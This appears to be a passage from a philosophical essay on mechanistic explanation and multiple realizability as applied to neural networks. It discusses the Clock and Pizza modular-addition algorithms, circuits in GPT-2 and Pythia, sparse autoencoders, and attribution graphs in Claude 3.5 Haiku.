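Someone can reject holism, accept that brains and networks have parts with definite functions, and still think the best explanation of what they do lies above the level of parts. If very different machinery can produce the same behavior, a description of the task, the algorithm or the process that shaped the system may cover many cases where a description of parts covers only one. Marr argued for starting with the task. Philosophers had already reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, using examples such as the octopus, which may feel pain even though its nervous system is very different from ours.

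### Putnam, Fodor and the hungry octopus

In the 1960s some philosophers held that every kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, as water is identical to H2O. Hilary Putnam argued against them in 1967. Applied to hunger, his argument runs as follows:

1. If hunger is identical to some physical-chemical state of the brain, every hungry animal must be in that state.
2. Humans and octopuses both get hungry.
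3. Their brains are so different that they almost certainly share no such state.
4. Hunger is therefore almost certainly not a physical-chemical state of the brain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that a single counterexample would refute the identity theory, because the theory covered every kind of mental state. Putnam proposed instead that hunger is a functional state, defined by what causes it and what it leads to. Anything in a state with those causes and effects could then be hungry, whatever its brain was made of.

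Jerry Fodor turned this into an argument against reduction in 1974. On Nagel's model, reducing a science requires bridge laws that match its kinds with kinds in a lower-level science. Fodor's example was money, which can consist of coins, banknotes or strings of shells. A bridge law for money would have to list every alternative. Fodor held that such a list is not a kind that figures in the laws of physics, because its items have nothing relevant in common physically. If hunger and memory resemble money in this respect, nobody can derive the laws of psychology from those of physics, even though every thought is a physical event.

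Mechanists explain one kind of system at a time and don't need bridge laws, so many philosophers were wrong to infer that psychologists can largely ignore the brain. The existence of glue traps limits how many mousetraps a spring-based explanation covers, but doesn't refute it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Robert Richardson, later Bechtel's coauthor, was among those who denied that reduction requires matching kinds.

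Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, objected that Putnam's comparison mixes two grains of description. He described hunger very coarsely, counting humans and octopuses as sharing it because both look for food, but compared their brains very finely, by their chemistry. Their hunger also differs at a finer grain, since they seek different foods in different ways and under different conditions, and their brains might count as alike at a coarser one. In either case, mental states and brain states would match one to one.

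Neuroscientists already compare brains at a coarse grain. Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map divides the human cortex into 47 areas. He drew on 55 species of mammals and gave the same number to areas he considered equivalent. Researchers who average brain scans across people also assume that different brains do the same task in roughly the same place, and the averages would show little if this were false. Bechtel and Mundale add that knowledge of the brain has improved psychology. In the early 1980s Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin used lesions in monkeys to distinguish a visual pathway that analyzes what an object is from one that analyzes where it is. This division later proved too simple, but Bechtel and Mundale doubt that anyone would have proposed it from behavior alone.

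These examples all come from mammals, which inherited similar brains from common ancestors. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, argues that such similarities are the wrong evidence and that researchers should look at traits that evolved independently. The octopus is a good candidate because its last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system.

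Matching the grains also has a drawback. If we describe an octopus's brain coarsely enough to match a human's, our description may be no more specific than "the circuits that make the animal look for food". Putnam could accept that description, because it identifies the circuits by their function. To refute him, a mechanist needs a description coarse enough to hold across different systems but specific enough to explain how they work. Whether such descriptions exist is an empirical question, and trained networks are a convenient place to look for them.

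### Behavior before neurons

Multiple realizability also supports an argument about research strategy. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, point out that different circuits can produce the same behavior and that one circuit can take part in several behaviors. Recordings from neurons therefore don't reveal which process the neurons carry out. They recommend that, in most cases, neuroscientists divide a behavior into component processes through careful experiments on whole animals before turning to the neurons. Interventions on neurons can establish what causes a behavior, but they distinguish this from understanding it.

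One of their examples is mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action with a particular goal and when it watches another individual do so. Some researchers reasoned that these neurons reflect the monkey's own intention when it acts, so if they respond in the same way when it watches, the monkey must understand the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues reply that nobody had shown, independently of the neurons, that the monkey had this understanding. An experimenter could test for it by, for instance, rewarding a monkey for predicting what a person will do next when the same movement serves different goals. Without such evidence, researchers may be using the neurons to explain a capacity the monkey does not have, which was the first mistake on Craver's list.

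They also describe a case where the order they recommend worked well. Observations of freely swimming zebrafish larvae showed that a larva turns both eyes inward when it detects prey, and in no other behavior. Researchers could then hold a larva still, show it artificial prey on a screen, and tell from its eyes whether it was hunting.

Krakauer and colleagues still call for decomposition, but they want behavior decomposed first. This order seems too strict as a general rule. Liebig analyzed the task of nutrition before anyone could check the parts, and he produced a tidy set of reactions that animals do not use. Ungerleider and Mishkin's division of vision started from the brain. The complaint about mirror neurons holds in either order, because researchers need evidence that a capacity exists before they credit neurons with it.

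### Understanding the recipe instead of the weights

When a system learns, researchers can study the process that produced it as well as its behavior and parts. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, though after training, millions of weights determine what the network does. Engineers understand the code well enough to teach it and adapt it to new problems, but Lillicrap and Kording thought nobody could say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

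They argue that understanding requires a compact description, and that some abilities don't have one. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, although it has 255,168 possible games. For Go, they suppose 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices each, or 10^1600 games. A principle that ruled out half of these games would still leave about 10^1599.7. Good play seems to depend on a very large number of such principles, and any short list omits too much. Everyday knowledge is similar. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, and nobody could derive these facts from anything simpler. A network that matches human performance has to store a great many such facts.

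The recipe for a network can be compact. It consists of an architecture, an objective (the measure of error that training reduces) and a learning rule, together with data that we can collect but not summarize. In the same year, Blake Richards and colleagues, including Lillicrap and Kording, proposed that neuroscientists also organize their work around the first three components, and ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott have since argued, by comparison with other complex systems, that researchers should not expect compact explanations of what goes on inside networks.

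The training recipe explains some things well. A language model continues "The plumber melted the lead" by mentioning pipes because people who write about plumbers often mention pipes, and gradient descent favors weights that predict what people write. This explanation applies to nearly every well-trained model, but it doesn't show whether a particular model relies on "plumber" or on "melted", or how that model will continue the sentence if "plumber" is replaced with "roofer".

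The argument from compactness is also weaker than it looks. Lillicrap and Kording are right that nobody could write down everything a network has learned on a few pages, but an explanation of one capacity doesn't have to include all of that. Similarly, a page is enough to explain how a large library's catalog works, even though it couldn't summarize the library's contents.

Understanding the code may also explain less than they suggest. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that engineers still find training methods largely by trial and error, because nobody has a unified account of why the methods work. (The lead author is Jamie Simon, not Herbert Simon.) They characterize a learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. All of these can be inspected, but their interactions are hard to understand. They predict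 that a mathematical theory, which they call learning mechanics, will derive quantities such as a network's average error from the equations of training.

Their examples include a result about step sizes, which engineers choose before training. The best step size usually changes with a network's width, and finding it by trial on a very large network is expensive. Mathematicians studied what happens as width goes to infinity and worked out how to scale the initial weights and the steps so that the best setting stays almost constant. Engineers can now tune a small network and reuse its settings in a large one. The mathematics doesn't fully explain why this works so well at the widths engineers use.

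Physicists make similar predictions about gases without tracking individual molecules. Lillicrap and Kording had warned that this comparison is misleading because brain cells, unlike gas molecules, are not interchangeable. Jamie Simon and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by trying to predict coarse statistics of learning rather than what a network has learned about a particular subject.

For the same reason, Simon and colleagues don't expect their theory of learning to replace mechanistic interpretability. They think the theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, while interpretability is still largely qualitative, so they propose that the two fields help each other. Interpretability researchers often assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, that features and circuits are located in particular components, that only a few of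 them matter for any given input, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A theory of learning could establish when these assumptions hold and explain how mechanisms form during training. The group hopes it will do for networks what evolution does for biology. In return, interpretability gives theorists specific things to explain, such as the circles that appear inside networks trained to do arithmetic. This position is more modest than Lillicrap and Kording's, because it uses the recipe to explain the parts rather than to replace them.

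### One task, one algorithm or two

Researchers train small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face (on a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1), because they know exactly what the networks have to compute. The task is also a clean test of multiple realizability. If networks trained on the same task and data learn different algorithms, no account of how one of them works will cover the others.

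In 2023 this seemed to have happened. Neel Nanda and colleagues had described a network that adds numbers as angles, an algorithm now known as the Clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that very similar networks appeared to use another one, which they named the Pizza. They used a dial with 59 numbers. Both algorithms place a number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/59 and *k* is a whole number. The Clock multiplies the coordinates of the two points to find the point at the sum of their angles, using identities such as

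cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)).

It then gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest for the right answer. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points and works out the sum from the line through the center on which the midpoint lies. Its score is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, so the signal weakens as the two numbers move apart on the circle. On a twelve-hour dial with *k* = 1, the right answer gets these scores:

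| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the dial, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the center and the Pizza cannot distinguish their sums. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of *k*, so that a pair far apart on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted their Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

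In the network that Zhong and colleagues classified as a Pizza, attention always mixed the two inputs equally, while the Clock network could adjust its attention. The Pizza network's score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs, but the Clock network's hardly did. When the researchers isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

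Taken at face value, these results support Fodor, since the task description covers both networks and neither algorithm does. They give less support to someone who wants to stop explaining at the level of the algorithm. One couldn't predict from the task or the data that one network will give its weakest answers to numbers on opposite sides of the dial. Zhong and colleagues also found that small changes in training settings and starting weights could change the algorithm, and that some networks ran several imperfect versions in parallel.

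Later work has undermined the claim that there were two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, examined both kinds of network and simpler ones without attention. In all of them, most first-layer units computed approximately the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave of the same frequency in *b*. Units that share a frequency narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and several frequencies together single out one.

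This resembles the method of the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and of 10 when divided by 13. It must be one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and also one of 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it is 10. The networks do this approximately, because their units also respond, more weakly, to neighbors of the best candidates. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their lists differently. They think researchers saw disagreement because they mixed levels of abstraction, which is close to Bechtel and Mundale's diagnosis of the argument about octopuses.

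Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, then found more detailed similarities between the networks. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and looked at all the first-layer units of one frequency together. In the Clock network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in those units' inputs, and the pairs of numbers filled a disc, just as in the Pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two architectures gave nearly indistinguishable results. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. The networks still differ in their outputs, as Zhong and colleagues measured, and that difference needs an explanation. A network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of mixed together, formed a doughnut-shaped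 surface in four dimensions, of which the disc is a flat projection.

Modular addition is therefore no longer a clear case of one task and two algorithms. Putnam's point still holds for the weights. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's answers, so adding on a dial does not require any particular list of weights. But the description in terms of waves and discs holds across hundreds of networks and still explains how they reach an answer, which is the kind of description the mechanist needed. Researchers found it by studying units in groups, so it is not a reason to ignore the inside of the network. The result may not extend far, because the strict mathematical structure of arithmetic on a dial could leave little room for other algorithms, while a task such as continuing a sentence may leave much more.

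### One algorithm, different heads

In a stronger form of multiple realizability, a single system realizes the same state in different ways at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this form more radical because each individual might then need its own list of physical states for every mental kind. Artificial neural networks seem to do this during training.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the Pythia language models, whose developers saved 154 copies of each model during training. One task was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The models do this in three steps. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Other heads use this to steer later ones away from "John". "Name-mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the end, while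 another group lowers the probability of the repeated name.

In a model with 160 million weights, one head in the fifth layer became a name mover after about 4 billion chunks of text and abruptly stopped after 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed about the same. Tigges and colleagues also measured how much of each step depended on heads with the expected role. That share stayed above 70% for copying or suppressing names and was generally above 50% for the other steps, and it did not shift dramatically when the heads changed. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights, used much the same algorithm, though their circuits included a type of head that the smaller model's circuit lacked.

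This supports explaining above the level of particular heads, but not above the level of parts altogether. The stable algorithm is a set of operations, assigned to heads that pass information to one another. This functional decomposition stayed the same during training, and only the localization, or which heads performed which operations, kept changing. In the same way, we explain how a football team defends by saying what the goalkeeper does, whichever player is in goal.

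Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use this case to recommend that researchers treat their choice of level as a hypothesis and check what stays the same when conditions change. The check may lead to a more abstract description or support the original one. This approach seems better than preferring higher levels by default, especially since Tigges and colleagues tested only simple tasks on one family of models and expect that harder tasks could give different results.

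Anyone who wants to intervene on the network still needs to know which head does which job, because this changes during training. Suppose a researcher found the name mover in the fifth layer after 10 billion chunks of text. If that head no longer did the job after 40 billion, switching it off then would not remove the name mover. She could infer from the three-step algorithm that some other head had to be copying "Mary", but she would have to search the network again to find it.

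## The case for explaining trained networks as biologists explain organisms

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study every sufficiently complex AI system the way biologists study a new species. A biologist may expect each new species to have something that functions like a liver, but she has to find the organ by experiment. Similarly, engineers choose the training procedure, but they have to discover how the resulting system is organized. Kästner and Crook therefore recommend the strategies of the life sciences, including decomposition, localization and recomposition.

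Kästner and Crook argue against the usual practice in explainable AI of building separate tools for separate needs. One tool, LIME, uses a simple weighted sum to approximate how a classifier treats a single case, which shows which properties of the input counted most. Other tools identify what would have changed a decision, such as how much more a rejected loan applicant would have had to earn. Kästner and Crook accept that these tools do their jobs. But they think no collection of such results can explain how the system works, and people need that explanation to anticipate what the system will do with unfamiliar inputs.

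CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, may classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on it. A tool like LIME can show that the label influenced the classification, but not why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internal units found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and suggests that other labels will cause similar ones.

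Kästner and Crook's main example is a set of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues generated images that activated each unit as strongly as possible, and sorted the units of the first five layers into families by what they responded to. They then followed the connections backward from the units that seemed to detect curves. They found that early units respond to simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the detectors combine those into curves. The detectors might have recognized only a few curved objects, so the team tested them with artificial curves in different colors, filled and unfilled, and the detectors responded to all of them. Finally, the team set the weights of an empty network by hand to build curves from edges in the same way, and its curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

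The last step, recomposition, is unusually strong evidence because it shows that the described parts and connections are enough to produce the phenomenon. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, uses the same case to match the mechanists' vocabulary to networks. Units, filters and circuits are the parts, and the calculations they carry out are the operations. Sorting and visualizing units is decomposition, and tracing a task to particular units is localization. However, the case is favorable because a curve is easy to recognize in a picture and the circuit has only about 50,000 weights.

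Kästner and Crook argue that networks can be explained this way despite their size, which had already reached 175 billion weights in GPT-3. They say that researchers look for patterns, which involve many weights at once and often recur, and that a useful explanation need not go down to single weights. Critics also point out that biologists' methods have not yet explained the brain. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers have complete access to a network and can perform any experiment on it. That is a real advantage, but researchers still need good guesses about the parts to choose among the countless possible experiments.

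In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think the philosophy of mechanisms can improve those guesses. Mechanists begin with behavior, because it supplies the phenomenon to be explained and because patterns of error, such as the error with the labeled apple, can distinguish one mechanism from another. Interpretability researchers often see the study of behavior as superficial and contrast their own work with it. Williams and colleagues also reject the charge that the field is reductionist, since a mechanist can explain a part by its own smaller parts without treating the smaller parts as more real.

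### Features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers need to identify candidate parts before they can assign operations to them. Early researchers tried single units, much as neuroscientists had taken the neuron to be the basic unit of the nervous system. But many units respond to several unrelated things, so most researchers in the field now look for features instead.

A feature is a property of a network's input that the network represents, often as a direction in its space of activations. If a layer has 500 units, its activations are a list of 500 numbers, and a direction is a pattern of proportions among those numbers. Williams and colleagues warn that researchers use "feature" both for the property, such as being about plumbing, and for the direction that represents it. Philosophers call these the content and the vehicle of a representation. The distinction is useful because a researcher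 can be right that a network represents plumbing but wrong about which direction represents it.

Directions matter because a layer can have more of them than it has units. Suppose a network has to represent three features with two units. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

- plumbing: (1, 0)
- music: (−0.5, 0.87)
- cooking: (−0.5, −0.87)

A detector for one feature multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. When a text is only about plumbing, the activations are (1, 0), and the detectors for plumbing, music and cooking give 1, 0 and 0. When it is about plumbing and music, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the detectors give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right features at half strength. When all three features are present, they cancel out, and every detector gives 0. This arrangement,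 which researchers call superposition, works well only if the features rarely occur together. It also explains why single units are hard to interpret, since the first unit here responds to all three features.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such features from the activations alone. For each list of activations **x**, it computes a strength for every item in a long list of possible features. The strengths *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₘ are zero or positive. It then rebuilds the activations as

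**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**d**ₘ,

where **b** is a constant and each **d** is the direction for one feature. In a common version, training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large number of activations:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ).

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a charge for using features, and λ sets how high the charge is. Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions above, **b** is zero, λ is 0.1 and the activations are (1, 0). Describing them as plumbing at strength 1 costs 0.1. Plumbing at strength 2 with music and cooking at strength 1 would rebuild them just as well but cost 0.4, so the charge favors the shorter description. It also introduces a small error. Plumbing at strength 0.95 costs 0.0025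 + 0.095 = 0.0975, slightly less than the correct answer. (The directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the charge with tiny strengths and very long directions.)

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to divide a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, including Hebrew text, legal language and DNA sequences. Rabiza reports that a human rater, not told which were which, found the features much easier to interpret than the units. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with a version rebuilt from 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the autoencoder had evidently missed much of what GPT-4 used. The features an autoencoder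 finds also depend on the experimenter's settings and data.

Features become part of an explanation when researchers find out how they affect one another. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats the whole network as a graph, with components as nodes and weighted connections as edges, and defines a circuit as a subset of those nodes and edges. The nodes may be features, units or attention heads.

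### Dividing, describing and validating

Sharkey and colleagues set out a three-step procedure in which researchers divide a network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test those hypotheses. If a test fails, researchers revise either the hypotheses or the division.

Biochemists went through much the same steps with fermentation. Harden and Young divided yeast juice into fractions. Neuberg worked out what one part, an enzyme, does. Biochemists tested whether the parts produced fermentation by remixing the fractions and, later, by combining measured enzymes in a model. Neuberg's proposed sequence of reactions failed because it gave phosphate no role, and biochemists revised it.

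The first step, identifying the parts, is harder in networks than in organisms. Microscopists could see the folds in a mitochondrion before anyone knew what the folds did. Network researchers can see the units and attention heads, but they doubt that these are the working parts, so they have to compute better candidates. Any method for doing so depends on assumptions about what parts are like. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that features are directions in activation space and that only a few are present at once.

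Sharkey and colleagues also describe the opposite approach, in which a researcher starts from a concept, such as the language a text is written in, and looks for the component that represents it. This resembles Bechtel and Richardson's synthetic strategy, which they thought biologists needed alongside the analytic one. Network researchers probably need both as well, because a search guided only by human concepts could miss operations that nobody had thought of, such as one in the best-known circuit in a language model.

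### A circuit that chooses between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, handles the task that Tigges and colleagues later gave the Pythia models. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A language model computes a score for each possible next chunk of text, then converts the scores to probabilities. The right name scored on average 3.56 higher than the wrong one, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

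Choosing between the two names is a narrower task than completing the sentence. The right name received an average probability of only 49%, so other words received much of the rest. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the task, presumably because an answer also counts as wrong when the model gives a third word the highest probability.

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the scores with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced what one head passed directly to a chosen later component. The replacement came from a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". If the gap between the scores shrank, that path had carried information the model needed. They first looked for heads that directly affected the scores, then for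 heads that affected those heads, and so on. They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups:

| Heads | What they do | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name movers (3) | Attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy it to the output | The right name gets 59% of their attention on average. Given a name, they rank it among the top five outputs over 95% of the time; an average head does so less than 20% of the time |
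| Negative name movers (2) | Lower the score of the name they attend to | With their output reversed, they pass the same copying test 98% of the time |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Steer the name movers away from "John" | Replacing their output moves the name movers' attention back toward the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", find the first | In random text, they attend to earlier copies of the current chunk |
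| Induction heads | At the second "John", find the chunk that followed the first | In repeated random text, they attend to whatever came next the last time |
| Previous-token heads | Pass information about each chunk to the next one, which the induction heads rely on | They attend mainly to the preceding chunk |
| Backup name movers (8) | Copy the name if the main name movers are missing | They appear in the first test only after the name movers are gone |

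Besides confirming the predictable result that the model discards the repeated name, the experiments showed what information the heads exchange. The S-inhibition heads could make the name movers avoid the word "John" or the position where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues altered one kind of information at a time and found that the model uses both but relies more on position. Changing the position information from the duplicate-token and induction heads shrank the gap at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name while keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect. The early heads mainly pass on where the repeated name is, which a task analysis based on how people describe the problem would probably have missed.

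To measure how much of the behavior the circuit explains, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The average keeps what these sentences have in common, such as the presence of names, but removes information about which names appear. With only the circuit's heads intact, the gap was within 0.46 of the original 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the behavior. But Wang and colleagues left the layers of ordinary units between the heads working normally. The model could not do the task without these layers, and the researchers did not explain what they contribute.

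The 87% is also weaker evidence than it seems. A smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the whole model, even though the model uses those heads. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and compared the two. The circuit and the model still agreed when the removed heads were a random selection or an entire group. But when they searched for bad cases, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original gap. The whole model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

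The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model identifies the wrong name by noticing that it is repeated, repeating the right name should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model favored "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

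Even with these gaps, this is a complex localization. Different heads perform different operations, each operation makes sense as a step in the task, and several groups of heads have passed tests designed for their particular job. In 1993, Bechtel and Richardson expected no such subtasks in connectionist networks. The heads are much larger than the units they had in mind, but training produced the division of labor among the heads.

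### Tracing the steps in larger models

Wang and colleagues needed a long series of experiments to explain how a small model handles one kind of sentence. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed a faster method on an 18-layer model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic had already released. They compare training to evolution because both are simple processes that produce intricate results, but they warn that a feature is much less clearly defined than a cell.

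The researchers first built a replacement model, in which 30 million learned features replace Haiku's ordinary units. The features come from a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs a single set of activations. For each prompt, the researchers added an error term wherever the replacement differed from the original model, and they fixed the attention shares at the values they had in the original.

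With those values fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. If a "Dallas" feature has strength 2, and each unit of its strength adds 0.6 to the input of a "Texas" feature, it contributes 1.2. An attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow. The researchers delete the weak arrows and group features with similar meanings.

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed two steps, though memorizing a similar sentence could have been enough. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to favor "Austin". A weaker route led directly from Dallas to Austin.

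Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for saying a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened those for saying a capital but had little effect on the Texas features. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from a version of the sentence about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". In some of these experiments, the method guarantees that certain features will respond as the graph predicts, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the changes in Haiku's answers, which it doesn't guarantee.

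They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those, they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so it cannot explain why a head attends to one word instead of another. Most of what Wang and colleagues explained about the Mary and John sentence was why heads attend to particular words.

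Researchers have extended the method to other networks and automated more of it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that take images as well as text, with human experts choosing the final circuit. *ADAG* (2026) presents a program that groups a graph's components by their roles and describes each group in words. The components are ordinary units, which other researchers had given up on using as parts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), language models do the labeling and grouping. The paper tests this on one model, with 15 graphs for reference, and the grouping ignores the layer and word a feature belongs to.

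A graph still covers very little. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating network, states that each graph explains one feature at one position and one stage of the process, not a whole image. Lindsey and colleagues' graphs each explain one word after one prompt. This is a problem for Kästner and Crook, who criticized other tools for explaining one case at a time.

They can answer that biologists also work on one phenomenon at a time, and that explaining fermentation didn't explain the whole yeast cell. But the enzymes of fermentation do the same jobs whenever yeast ferments sugar, and researchers can't tell from one graph whether its features are as consistent. The graphs for Dallas and Oakland are a start, since they have the same structure with different cities and states. A graph becomes a mechanistic explanation of a capacity when researchers show that its parts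 do the same jobs across many prompts.

### Whether a piece of software can be a part

Rabiza considers an objection from stricter mechanists, who require a full explanation to describe the physical structure of the parts. Unlike a heart valve, which is a piece of tissue in a definite place, an attention head is a step in a calculation. The same transistors may compute one head now and another a moment later.

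His first reply is that an account of a network is a mechanism sketch, which deliberately omits physical detail. The sketch still implies something about the hardware, because any computer that runs the network must be able to store and distinguish all the necessary values. His second reply is that networks are functional mechanisms, whose components serve the purpose of computing. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini says the same of Turing machines, which are imaginary computers defined by a tape and a device that reads and writes on it. The tape and the device explain what the machine computes, even if nobody builds it.

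The first reply seems good enough. When Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output, they changed numbers in a running computer, and this changed the model's answer. A head therefore has effects that an experimenter can produce and measure. It also has a place in an organization, which depends on which calculations supply its input and not on where it sits on a chip. The second reply helps less. Engineers built GPT-2 to compute, but nobody gave any head the purpose of copying names. However, the minimal definition of a mechanism doesn't require such a purpose.

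Features are a harder case, because a direction found by an autoencoder isn't a step in the original network's calculation. A researcher can push activations in any direction and will often change the output, but that doesn't make the direction a working part, just as damaging one of Craver's cubes of heart tissue might affect pumping without the cube being a working part. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt a stricter test from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information in its task, and an experimenter can make the network misrepresent the property by changing the activations. Swapping Texas for California is good evidence for the last two conditions, since Haiku continued as if Dallas were in California.

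### Whether networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim, more boldly, that a network that handles new data well already contains an explanation of its own behavior, in the computations it performs on its representations, and that researchers can extract it. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if it also matches the activations at each layer. The rule "output the name that occurs once" would reproduce nearly all of GPT-2's choices between Mary and John, but it isn't explanatorily faithful because it leaves out the heads that carry information about positions.

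Putnam argued that it would be a miracle for scientific theories to make accurate new predictions if they were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt this argument to networks and to researchers' explanations of them. If a network predicts new data very well, they argue, its representations probably correspond to real things. Similarly, if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the results of interventions, it probably describes the network's actual mechanism.

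The philosopher Bas van Fraassen answered Putnam's argument by pointing out that scientists discard theories that fail, so the success of the survivors is no miracle. Gradient descent selects weights even more directly for good predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that selection on old data doesn't explain success on new data, which requires the network to have picked up some real regularity. This seems right, but the regularity may not be the one we expect. CLIP did well on ordinary images using units that respond to a written word much as they do to the object it names. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks rely on memorized answers or a collection of faulty shortcuts.

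Their own example makes the second application look weaker. They cite Nanda's account of modular addition as an explanation that is faithful in their sense. But in the same year, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock algorithm, which came from that account, does not arise naturally in trained networks. If that conclusion is right, an account can closely match a network's activations and still be wrong about how the network combines them.

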